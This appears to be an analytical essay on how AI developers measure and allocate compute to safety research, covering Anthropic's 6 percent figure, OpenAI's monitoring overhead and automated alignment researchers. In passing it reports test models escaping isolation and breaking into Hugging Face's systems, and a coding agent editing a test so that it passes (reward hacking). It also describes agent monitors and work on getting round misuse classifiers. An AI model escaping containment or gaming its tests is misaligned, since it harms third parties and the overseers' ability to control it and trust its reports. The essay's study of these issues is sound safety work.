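The publication data support the claim that safety was a small part of published AI research in 2023, and show that it has since grown. They are poor evidence about company budgets, the call's main target. For *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News asked AI companies in 2025 how much of their compute went to safety research. None gave a number, although Anthropic has since published its figure of 6 percent.

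### A third of the money and a third of the chips

Hinton told CBS News that companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety research. In earlier papers, he and his co-authors had called for a third of the R&D budget, which can be a very different amount.

A hypothetical laboratory has an R&D budget of $300 million, with $200 million for compute and $100 million for staff. Its safety researchers are well paid and mostly work on theory and small models. The first row of the table shows what happens if it gives them a third of the budget.

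| Plan | Safety staff | Safety compute | Share of R&D budget | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the budget, mostly for people | $70 million | $30 million | 33% | 15% |
| A third of the budget, mostly for chips | $10 million | $90 million | 33% | 45% |
| A third of the compute, with a small staff | $10 million | $67 million | 26% | 33% |

The laboratory could meet the academics' budget target while giving safety less than half the compute that Hinton wanted. It could also give safety a third of its compute and still miss that target.

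Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on everything else combined. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. If all the staff worked in R&D, that budget was $255 million, and a third of it was $85 million. Z.ai could in theory reach the target by moving every employee to safety along with 7 percent of its research compute. To reach it with compute alone, Z.ai would need to give safety 46 percent of its research compute.

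Hinton's version is also ambiguous about which compute it covers. A third of Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2025 would be nearly $2.3 billion, or 55 percent of what it spent on research compute.

It is sensible to set the target in money because researchers can then choose between engineers and chips, and some useful safety work needs few chips. But when a company is short of compute, a budget doesn't guarantee access to it. A third of the budget would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team much if other teams had still been given chips first.

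### Objections

Neither paper contains a calculation that arrives at a third, and neither does the Dialogues statement. The exact number arguably matters little while the share is in single digits, since the premises justify an increase whether the right answer is 15 percent or 50. But without a derivation, the academics have no good answer to a company that reaches 10 percent and decides that is enough.

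The field may also be unable to use so much money. Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025 on research compute, staff and other costs apart from serving customers. If all of that counted as R&D, a third would be $2.3 billion at one company. There are not enough experienced safety researchers to spend that much well next year, and a rush to hire could produce a lot of weak work.

The conference count is the best evidence against this objection. Safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the established field. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the researchers could retrieve, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on their list. Scientists from neighbouring fields evidently do move into safety. The researchers still recommend working on the quality and relevance of safety research, not only on the number of papers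 and people. Raising safety's share of research budgets gradually over several years would deal with much of the problem.

A more serious difficulty is that a company could meet the target by relabelling work it already does. ETO's definition includes testing and validating AI systems where they are used, and even training users. Much of that is ordinary quality control. Alignment training was the second-largest area of safety research in the conference count, with 457 papers, and much of that work also improves the product. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some safety researchers had criticised the widening of the term "safety" to cover issues such as bias, while others had praised it.

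Government budgets are just as easy to relabel. A UK plan from October 2026 allocates £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The programmes include £70 million for a vulnerability centre and £60 million for a national cyber shield, which are mainly meant to protect the country from attacks. A minister could still describe the £415 million as two-thirds for AI safety, double the share the academics asked for.

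The *Science* article lists nine problems that an auditor can check spending against, so its proposal is harder to game than the preprint's. A company could still count anything that ensures "ethical use", and several of the nine problems, especially robustness, overlap with normal product development.

### Money and compute for outside researchers

No major developer or public funder appears to have adopted the one-third target. But support for researchers outside the companies has grown, which is closer to what the Dialogues participants asked of governments.

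The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and, DIGIT reported, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grantees, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. This included £5.6 million from OpenAI, which is less than two hours of the company's expected compute spending in 2026. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

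Nvidia made a larger commitment in October 2026, promising British academic laboratories $250 million of compute over five years, or $50 million a year, for research on the safety of AI agents (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026)). The laboratories will get computing capacity rather than cash, supplied by UK cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At $1.30 per GPU-hour, $50 million would keep about 4,400 H100s running all year. That is a lot for university researchers, but only 0.25 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

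The UK also announced a biosecurity laboratory that month, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in technology credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026). Research there on defences against AI-enabled biological threats would fall under resilience in the *Science* article's list. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, £200 million of credits would cost about £120 million to provide.

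Credits can also limit what researchers study. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A researcher could use the credits to test whether a model's safeguards survive further training, but would need other funding to hire an assistant.

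## What counts as safety compute, and what developers report

A company can raise its reported safety share by relabelling work it already does, and this is as easy with compute as with spending. In late summer 2026, Anthropic published a safety compute figure of 6 percent and OpenAI published one of 20 percent, but the two companies were measuring different things.

### From research to safeguards

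The narrowest definition of safety compute covers only alignment and interpretability research, which produces knowledge about models rather than a model that anyone will use.

A slightly wider definition also includes evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Before a release, a developer might have a new model attempt several hundred hacking tasks, twenty times each. This can use a lot of compute, because a model may work on one hard task for hours.

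After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and admit mistakes. Most of this training goes into the finished product.

Monitoring of AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or moving files, is newer. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes two monitoring systems at Anthropic. One checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reads transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for closer checks, and passes the roughly 50 most urgent to people.

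The widest definition also includes misuse classifiers, the models that screen customers' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, puts these classifiers in a separate category from research. That seems right, since a developer can run more of them without learning anything new about safety.

A developer could stretch the definition further to cover security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists security measures as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring and alignment. It also describes plans to have models continuously attack the company's defences in simulation, which would use compute.

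None of these definitions covers delaying work for safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The company says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But a delayed training run adds nothing to safety compute, so a developer could give up a lot for safety and report the same share as before.

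### Work that serves both purposes

Capability spillover is the gain in a model's abilities that results from safety work. Suppose a developer moves 10 chips from capability research to safety research, and each chip then advances capability 30 percent as much as it did before. The developer gives up 7 chips' worth of capability progress rather than 10.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that give safety research a constant share of compute, committing to one before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. The exception probably arises because a larger safety share then also brings dangerous capabilities closer.

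Training from human feedback has probably had the largest spillover of any safety method. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want, and it also made chatbots worth paying for. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

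Better oversight has a similar effect. A coding agent asked to repair a program that fails a test might instead edit the test so that the program always passes. Earning a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking. OpenAI says it is improving its reward models, which score a model's work during training, to catch more unsafe behaviour. It also says it is training its models to exploit graders less. A grader that catches the edited test makes the agent more trustworthy, and also a better programmer, because the agent then has to repair the program to earn the score.

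Interpretability research is harder to classify in advance. A team may build a tool to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and an engineer may later use it to find out why the model loses track of long documents. If the resulting fix goes into the next model, the experiments that produced the tool will have contributed to capability, even though they had no effect on it when the team ran them.

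Evaluations usually add less to capabilities, since measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't improve the model. But a collection of difficult hacking tasks with automatic scoring is also good training material, and it can advance capabilities if the developer later trains on it.

The plan behind OpenAI's 2023 pledge is perhaps the hardest to classify. The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher for safety work, but a system that can design and run experiments on AI models could also do capability research. Much of the compute OpenAI promised for safety could therefore have gone into training a more capable model.

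### Purpose or effect

The simplest way to classify such cases is by purpose. Work counts as safety research if the people doing it mainly want to make models less likely to cause harm. A developer can apply this rule at the start of a project, and it fits how researchers usually describe their work.

Dean and Larsen classify work by its effect instead. They count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports this work. The table applies both rules to the cases above.

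| Work | By purpose | By Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Safety | Not capability, unless the developer trains on the results |
| Training from human feedback | Depends on the aim the team gives | Capability |
| A grader that catches cheating on coding tasks | Safety | Capability |
| Interpretability tools that engineers also use for debugging | Safety | Capability |
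| Training an AI system to do alignment research | Safety | Capability |

Taken literally, "any" would make most useful safety research count as capability research, because almost anything researchers learn about a model could help someone improve it. But elsewhere Dean and Larsen define non-capability research as having "minimal" capability effects, and they say the exact definition isn't that important as long as a developer can't use compute from that category to advance capability by a large amount. On this looser reading, the interpretability tool might not count toward the capability total if engineers rarely used it.

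Dean and Larsen designed the rule to slow AI development, so they worry more about capability work being disguised as something else than about safety work being mislabeled. Westover and Sheffield (2026) state this preference explicitly in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and that lets reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They note that counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all their requirements. They prefer a more complicated definition because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. But if the definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for narrow safety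 work and narrow product development.

Dropping the safety exemption could make sense for a cap on capability research, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety share, because all safety research would then count as capability research. The effect rule also leaves some work, such as building a better billing page, that is neither capability research nor safety research.

Westover and Sheffield also say that activities needing little compute are negligible, so it hardly matters how a developer classifies them. This rule would reduce disputes, because a company would only have to argue about its largest projects. But it would have worked poorly for human feedback in 2022. Training the largest model with human feedback took less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's original training, yet it made a large difference to how useful the model was.

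I expect the purpose rule to overstate the safety share. A manager who needs another 5 percent of safety compute can easily rewrite a project's description, and outsiders can't inspect anyone's motives. A project's effects leave more evidence, such as the code that ran, the data it produced and the later models that used that data.

Another advantage of the effect rule is that it counts work a commitment is more likely to change. A company will usually pay for work that improves its product even if it hasn't promised to, but it doesn't have that reason to fund research that makes a model safer without making it easier to sell. The drawback is that a strict effect rule excludes some very useful work. Training a model to be honest about its mistakes wouldn't count, though it may do more for safety than another experiment on a small model.

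A developer could avoid much of the dispute by reporting mixed work separately. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests regular reports that divide compute into categories such as AI research, safety research and external inference. If the reports also had a category for mixed work, readers could choose whether to count it as safety. The exact line would also matter less if developers had to publish whatever they count as safety.

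### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

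Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. It did not count work that advances both safety and capability as safety research, IT之家 reports, and it left out the separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, so it calls the estimate conservative. It also cautions that the share does not directly measure its safety effort, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a leading model.

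Anthropic's treatment of mixed work is close to Dean and Larsen's rule, which appeared two months later. In their proposal's example report, an imaginary developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for non-capability research. Non-capability research is therefore about 6 percent of research compute (4/68), the same as Anthropic's share. Classifiers use another 4 percent of the imaginary developer's total compute, so counting them as safety would double the safety total.

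Excluding mixed work could matter even more. If such work took another 10 percent of Anthropic's research compute, a count based on purpose would have given 16 percent for the same week. The measurement also covered only a week, and any large training run under way that week would have lowered the share.

Two news reports agree on the 6 percent figure but differ on what a second figure from that week, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 says it is safety's share of the compute used for AI research done by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says it is the share of all research compute that went to AI research done by AI systems. The EconoTimes reading seems a little more likely, because the same article says Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to know that share before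 limiting it.

Anthropic's 6 percent can be compared with OpenAI's pledge by converting both to chips. Research accounted for around 60 percent of Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025. If it used the same share of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of that year, 6 percent of research compute was about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 percent of the company's total. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate alone gives a range of 30,000 to 62,000, and Anthropic probably had more chips by July. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 was 20,600 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's 6 percent was therefore probably about twice as much computing power as OpenAI's 20 percent, even if the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 machines every year. But Anthropic counted all kinds of safety research, while OpenAI promised its compute for the narrower problem of aligning superintelligence.

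Anthropic's caveat about need is fair, but it makes a low share hard to interpret. A company could report 6 percent whether its safety researchers have all the chips they want or it turns down half of their requests. Publishing the number of refused requests would help distinguish these cases. For OpenAI's Superalignment team, the reports of refusals were better evidence of a shortage than any percentage.

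Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and IT之家 notes that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and these evaluators would track figures like this one. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

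### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI gave its 20 percent figure in August 2026, after two alarming developments. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in OpenAI's tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability.

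OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which search the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

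OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the company says the figure varies substantially between workloads. A detector that uses little compute can run all the time because the investigators, which use much more, start only when it raises an alarm. If the detectors became more sensitive, the overhead would rise even if the models behaved no worse.

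Monitoring covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. Since 7 August it has also covered all other use of Astra with tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the developer then adjusts its parameters based on the score. Only the attempts are inference, so the 20 percent applies to just part of a training run's compute.

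To turn this overhead into a share of OpenAI's total compute, we would need to know how much inference the company monitors. If monitored inference takes 10 percent of the total, monitoring takes 2 percent. At this rate, monitoring could take at most 16.7 percent, if every other chip ran monitored inference. The maximum is below 20 percent because the total includes the monitoring chips.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge was also 20 percent, but of the compute it had secured by then, to be used for research over four years. The overhead is an estimate of the compute used for monitoring, which rises and falls with the amount of inference OpenAI monitors. It does not measure how much compute alignment researchers get. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead.

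OpenAI could still try to count the monitoring toward its pledge. Its 2024 restatement extended the 20 percent to safety efforts across the whole company, and monitoring models for data theft would easily qualify. At a 20 percent overhead, monitoring inference on 103,000 H100-equivalents would require another 20,600, which is the full pledged amount and about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The case would be much weaker under the pledge's original wording, because running a monitor mostly applies what researchers already know.

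### One company, several shares

A hypothetical company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as three years ago. It uses 40,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for capability research, and 8,000 are idle. The table divides the remaining 12,000 among five kinds of safety work and shows how the safety share grows as the definition widens. Research compute is 50,000, which excludes the chips that serve customers, run misuse classifiers or are idle.

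| Kind of work added to the definition | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of all compute | Share of research compute | Compared with the total three years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| Evaluations | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| Training models to behave well | 4,000 | 7,000 | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
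| Misuse classifiers | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12% | Not part of research | 120% |

The company could report anything from 2 to 120 percent without changing how it uses its compute. If it left out mixed work, monitoring and classifiers, it would report 6 percent of research compute, like Anthropic. A strict reading of Dean and Larsen's rule might lower the share further. If half of the alignment and interpretability compute also helped engineers debug models, only 2,000 of the 3,000 would remain, or 4 percent.

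The company could also report 20 percent in three other ways. Its alignment and interpretability research uses compute equal to 20 percent of what the company had three years ago, a measure that resembles OpenAI's pledge. All its safety work apart from classifiers uses 20 percent of its research compute. And if the 3,000 monitoring chips monitor inference on 15,000 others, its monitoring overhead is 20 percent. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures, and most readers would assume that a fifth of its chips were working on safety.

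A wide definition can also hide changes over time from a reader who sees only the total. If the company cuts alignment research in half to free chips for monitoring, the running total in the fourth row stays at 10,000.

### What current safety plans promise

In its August post, OpenAI does not say what share of its compute goes to alignment research. It writes only that it is continuing to "invest aggressively" in the field, which could mean almost any amount. Many workloads that use Astra had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI says it is moving safety and alignment work first. Until the move is finished, that priority may help a safety team more than a larger quota on machines it can't yet use.

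Anthropic does not appear to have promised a share either. Its 6 percent figure was measured over one week, and the share could fall to 3 percent without the company breaking any commitment. EconoTimes reports that the company discussed reserving compute for safety work, but only as an example of how such measurements might be useful.

Anthropic says its main public plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, groups its priorities under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. An archived goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets a target for results rather than promising compute. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic recorded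 the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any figure for safety research's share of their compute. Their 2025 safety frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, but none reserves compute for safety research.

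A goal like Anthropic's has advantages over a promised share of compute, because the company can't meet it by relabelling projects and gets no credit for chips that produce nothing. But Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the test and judged the result. Outcome goals also suit problems where researchers can already tell what success would be, such as finding more weaknesses than the bounty hunters did. They are much harder to write for a problem like aligning superintelligence, where nobody yet knows which experiments will work. For that kind of research, a promise of compute may be more realistic.

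## Whether safety research needs a large share of compute

A promise of compute helps safety research only if a shortage of compute is holding it back. That was apparently the case at OpenAI in 2024, when Jan Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get compute. But in 2026, Leike co-authored *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and others on Anthropic's alignment blog. They wrote that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", because they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them.

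Both accounts can be true, since one team may have been limited more by chips and the other more by people. AI agents that do research make the two limits harder to compare, because they use chips to do work that people would otherwise do.

### Turning compute into researchers

The argument for a very large share goes back to OpenAI's 2023 plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on "vast amounts of compute". OpenAI first needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to grade. It would then search the resulting model's behaviour and internal activity for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Jan Leike said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would then ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

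A team of 25 people would have had trouble using a fifth of OpenAI's chips, but automated researchers could use that whole share, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If each copy needed one H100, the 20,600 H100-equivalents in the pledge could run 20,600 automated researchers, with none left for their experiments. Under this plan, it would make sense to supply most of the compute only once the automated researcher works.

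In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that learning how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that there may be little time to do it if AI advances quickly. Human experts are slow and scarce, so automation may be the only way to do enough of the work in time.

When OpenAI announced the plan, Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level alignment researcher would itself be an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. OpenAI would therefore have had to build something close to the technology it was worried about before getting much help from it. Today's research agents fall short of that level, but they already do some of a researcher's work, so parts of the plan can be tested.

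### Experiments that need large models

The Superalignment team's research is some of the best evidence that model size matters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, some of them wrongly, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained the large model separately on correct labels to find out what it could do with good supervision.

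They measured success by the share of the gap between the small model and the well-supervised large model that the weak supervision recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weakly supervised score − supervisor's score) / (well-supervised score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the well-supervised model 90 and the weakly supervised model 75, the gap recovered is 15/30, or 50 percent.

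The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. In predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of it.

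The team then tried a method that rewards the student model for keeping its own confident answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. With small students, this did slightly worse than ordinary training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Researchers with only small models would have seen a slight loss and might well have dropped the method.

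But the paper is weaker evidence that safety research needs a lot of compute. Burns and colleagues adjusted models that OpenAI had already trained, which takes far less compute than training them from scratch. They also developed their methods without GPT-4, so they could find promising ideas on smaller models and then test them on the largest one. They say one advantage of their set-up is that it can work without expensive leading models.

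The team did need access to a whole family of models, including one of the best in the world. Even with a large compute grant, a university group could not have repeated the GPT-4 experiments without OpenAI's permission to train on its model. For this kind of work, access to models can matter more than the share of compute given to safety.

### How labour and compute combine

Research usually needs people and chips together. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, people need chips to test their ideas, and the chips are wasted unless someone has an idea worth testing. He uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed for capability research in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

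progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the speed of research at a given moment, and compute means the computing power researchers have for experiments. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, because their exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to 1. Doubling only labour raises progress by 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), and doubling only compute raises it by 37 percent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37).

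Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. The table applies all three versions to safety research. The last column shows the effect of raising safety's share of research compute from 6 percent, Anthropic's figure, to a third, with staff and total research compute unchanged.

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Progress if labour doubles | Progress if compute doubles | Progress if the share rises from 6 percent to a third |
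|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.46 times | 1.37 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.62 times | 1.23 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.23 times | 1.62 times | 3.3 times |

On Greenblatt's preferred numbers, safety research would go a little more than twice as fast with 5.5 times the compute. Researchers would have to work about four times as fast to get the same gain without more compute. Each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, so with the same staff, 16 times the compute would make research only 3.5 times as fast.

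Labour in this formula means how fast staff work rather than how many there are. Greenblatt notes that doubling everyone's speed is worth much more than doubling the number of employees, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate. Hiring would therefore raise progress by less than the table suggests.

The formula gives a very different answer if AI agents supply the labour, because a developer can then use extra compute to run both more agents and more experiments. Progress would grow in proportion to compute, so sixteen times the compute would give sixteen times the progress. That is the mathematical case for OpenAI's plan, but it assumes that twice as many agents achieve as much as the same agents working twice as fast. If doubling the number of agents were worth only a 1.4-fold speed-up, doubling all the compute would raise progress by about 65 percent.

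Other estimates of the exponents are similar. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a researcher's guess that overall research would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labour and compute about equal weight, so researchers would have to be about four times as productive for the same speedup. But Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, so their estimates may not be independent, and all three estimates are judgements rather than measurements.

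People disagree about how to interpret some evidence from Anthropic. Capability progress there was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra's account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli says METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to match, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

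If Tadepalli is right, a safety team that gets better AI assistants but no more chips will increasingly be short of compute. Cotra infers that AI may now make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If labour is ten times as productive, an extra chip is about 3.5 times as valuable to a safety team under the formula. The same is true for a capability team, so this is a reason to give research as a whole more of a company's compute. It supports a larger share for safety only if AI speeds up safety work more than capability work.

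### Whether the exponents carry over to safety

Greenblatt's exponents are for capability research, and there appear to be no published estimates for safety research. Such estimates would be hard to produce because safety progress has no standard unit, whereas capability researchers can measure progress by how much compute a new method saves in reaching the same performance. A team that discovers a new way models can deceive people has made progress, even though the models now look less safe.

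The compute exponent is probably lower for much of today's safety work. A researcher who is designing a test for deception or writing the argument that a model is safe to release needs time and good ideas more than chips. If the exponent for such work were 0.1, raising safety's share from 6 percent to a third would add only 19 percent to progress. The exponent could be much higher for experiments on the largest models, or for training several versions of a model to see whether they all show the same unwanted behavior. So a company should look at which projects its safety researchers would run with more chips before setting a share.

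The supply of safety researchers isn't fixed either. Leike told AXRP that he wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had not worked much on alignment, because he thought they could contribute a lot. The growth in conference papers since then suggests that many such people were willing to move into safety. Each new researcher also needs compute, so hiring makes a larger share of compute for safety more useful.

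### What automated researchers achieved with small experiments

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a limited version of the automated alignment researcher. The test covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

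An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where the other agents could read it. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

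The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, they closed 82 percent. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed one. But the comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best score, which is partly luck, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

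The experiments used very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, so the training took about 800 GPU-hours, worth around $1,000 at $1.30 an hour. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done this training in less than two seconds. Running the agents cost more, at roughly $4 an hour each. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so the same 240 hours of their work would cost $36,000.

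Automated researchers have also worked on the weak-to-strong problem from OpenAI's 2023 paper. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work. The project cost about $18,000. One percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would cost about $200 million a year, enough for about 11,000 such projects. A company would struggle to find 11,000 safety problems as well defined and as easy to score as this one.

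More attempts didn't always bring more progress. The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy, more than against any other failure, and made the least progress on it. Of those methods, 98 percent used the same basic approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Sycophancy may be harder to fix than the other failures, and across all ten, Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the ideas were and how well the agents did. But a hundred more agents would probably have used much of their compute on the same approach.

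These results come mostly from small models, but Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an Anthropic model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap in automated audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Small experiments can evidently produce methods that help with a leading model, at least for failures that show up in a short audit.

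Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to need more compute. Some may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, and each run uses one GPU for three days, researchers need 10,000 runs, or 720,000 GPU-hours, to see it about ten times. Testing 150 methods this way would take 108 million GPU-hours, about 0.7 percent of what the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could provide in a year. Testing them on ten such failures would take about 7 percent.

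These inputs are invented, but they show how safety research could go from needing almost no compute to needing a larger share than Anthropic reported in July. Better methods would reduce the compute needed. Chen and colleagues suggest finding short tests that predict the results of long ones, and training models to predict which fixes will work so that only the most promising get a long run.

Like the system the Superalignment team planned, these agents could also do capability research. If a developer replaced the deception tests with coding tests, the agents could look for ways to make a model better at programming.

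### Choosing and checking the work

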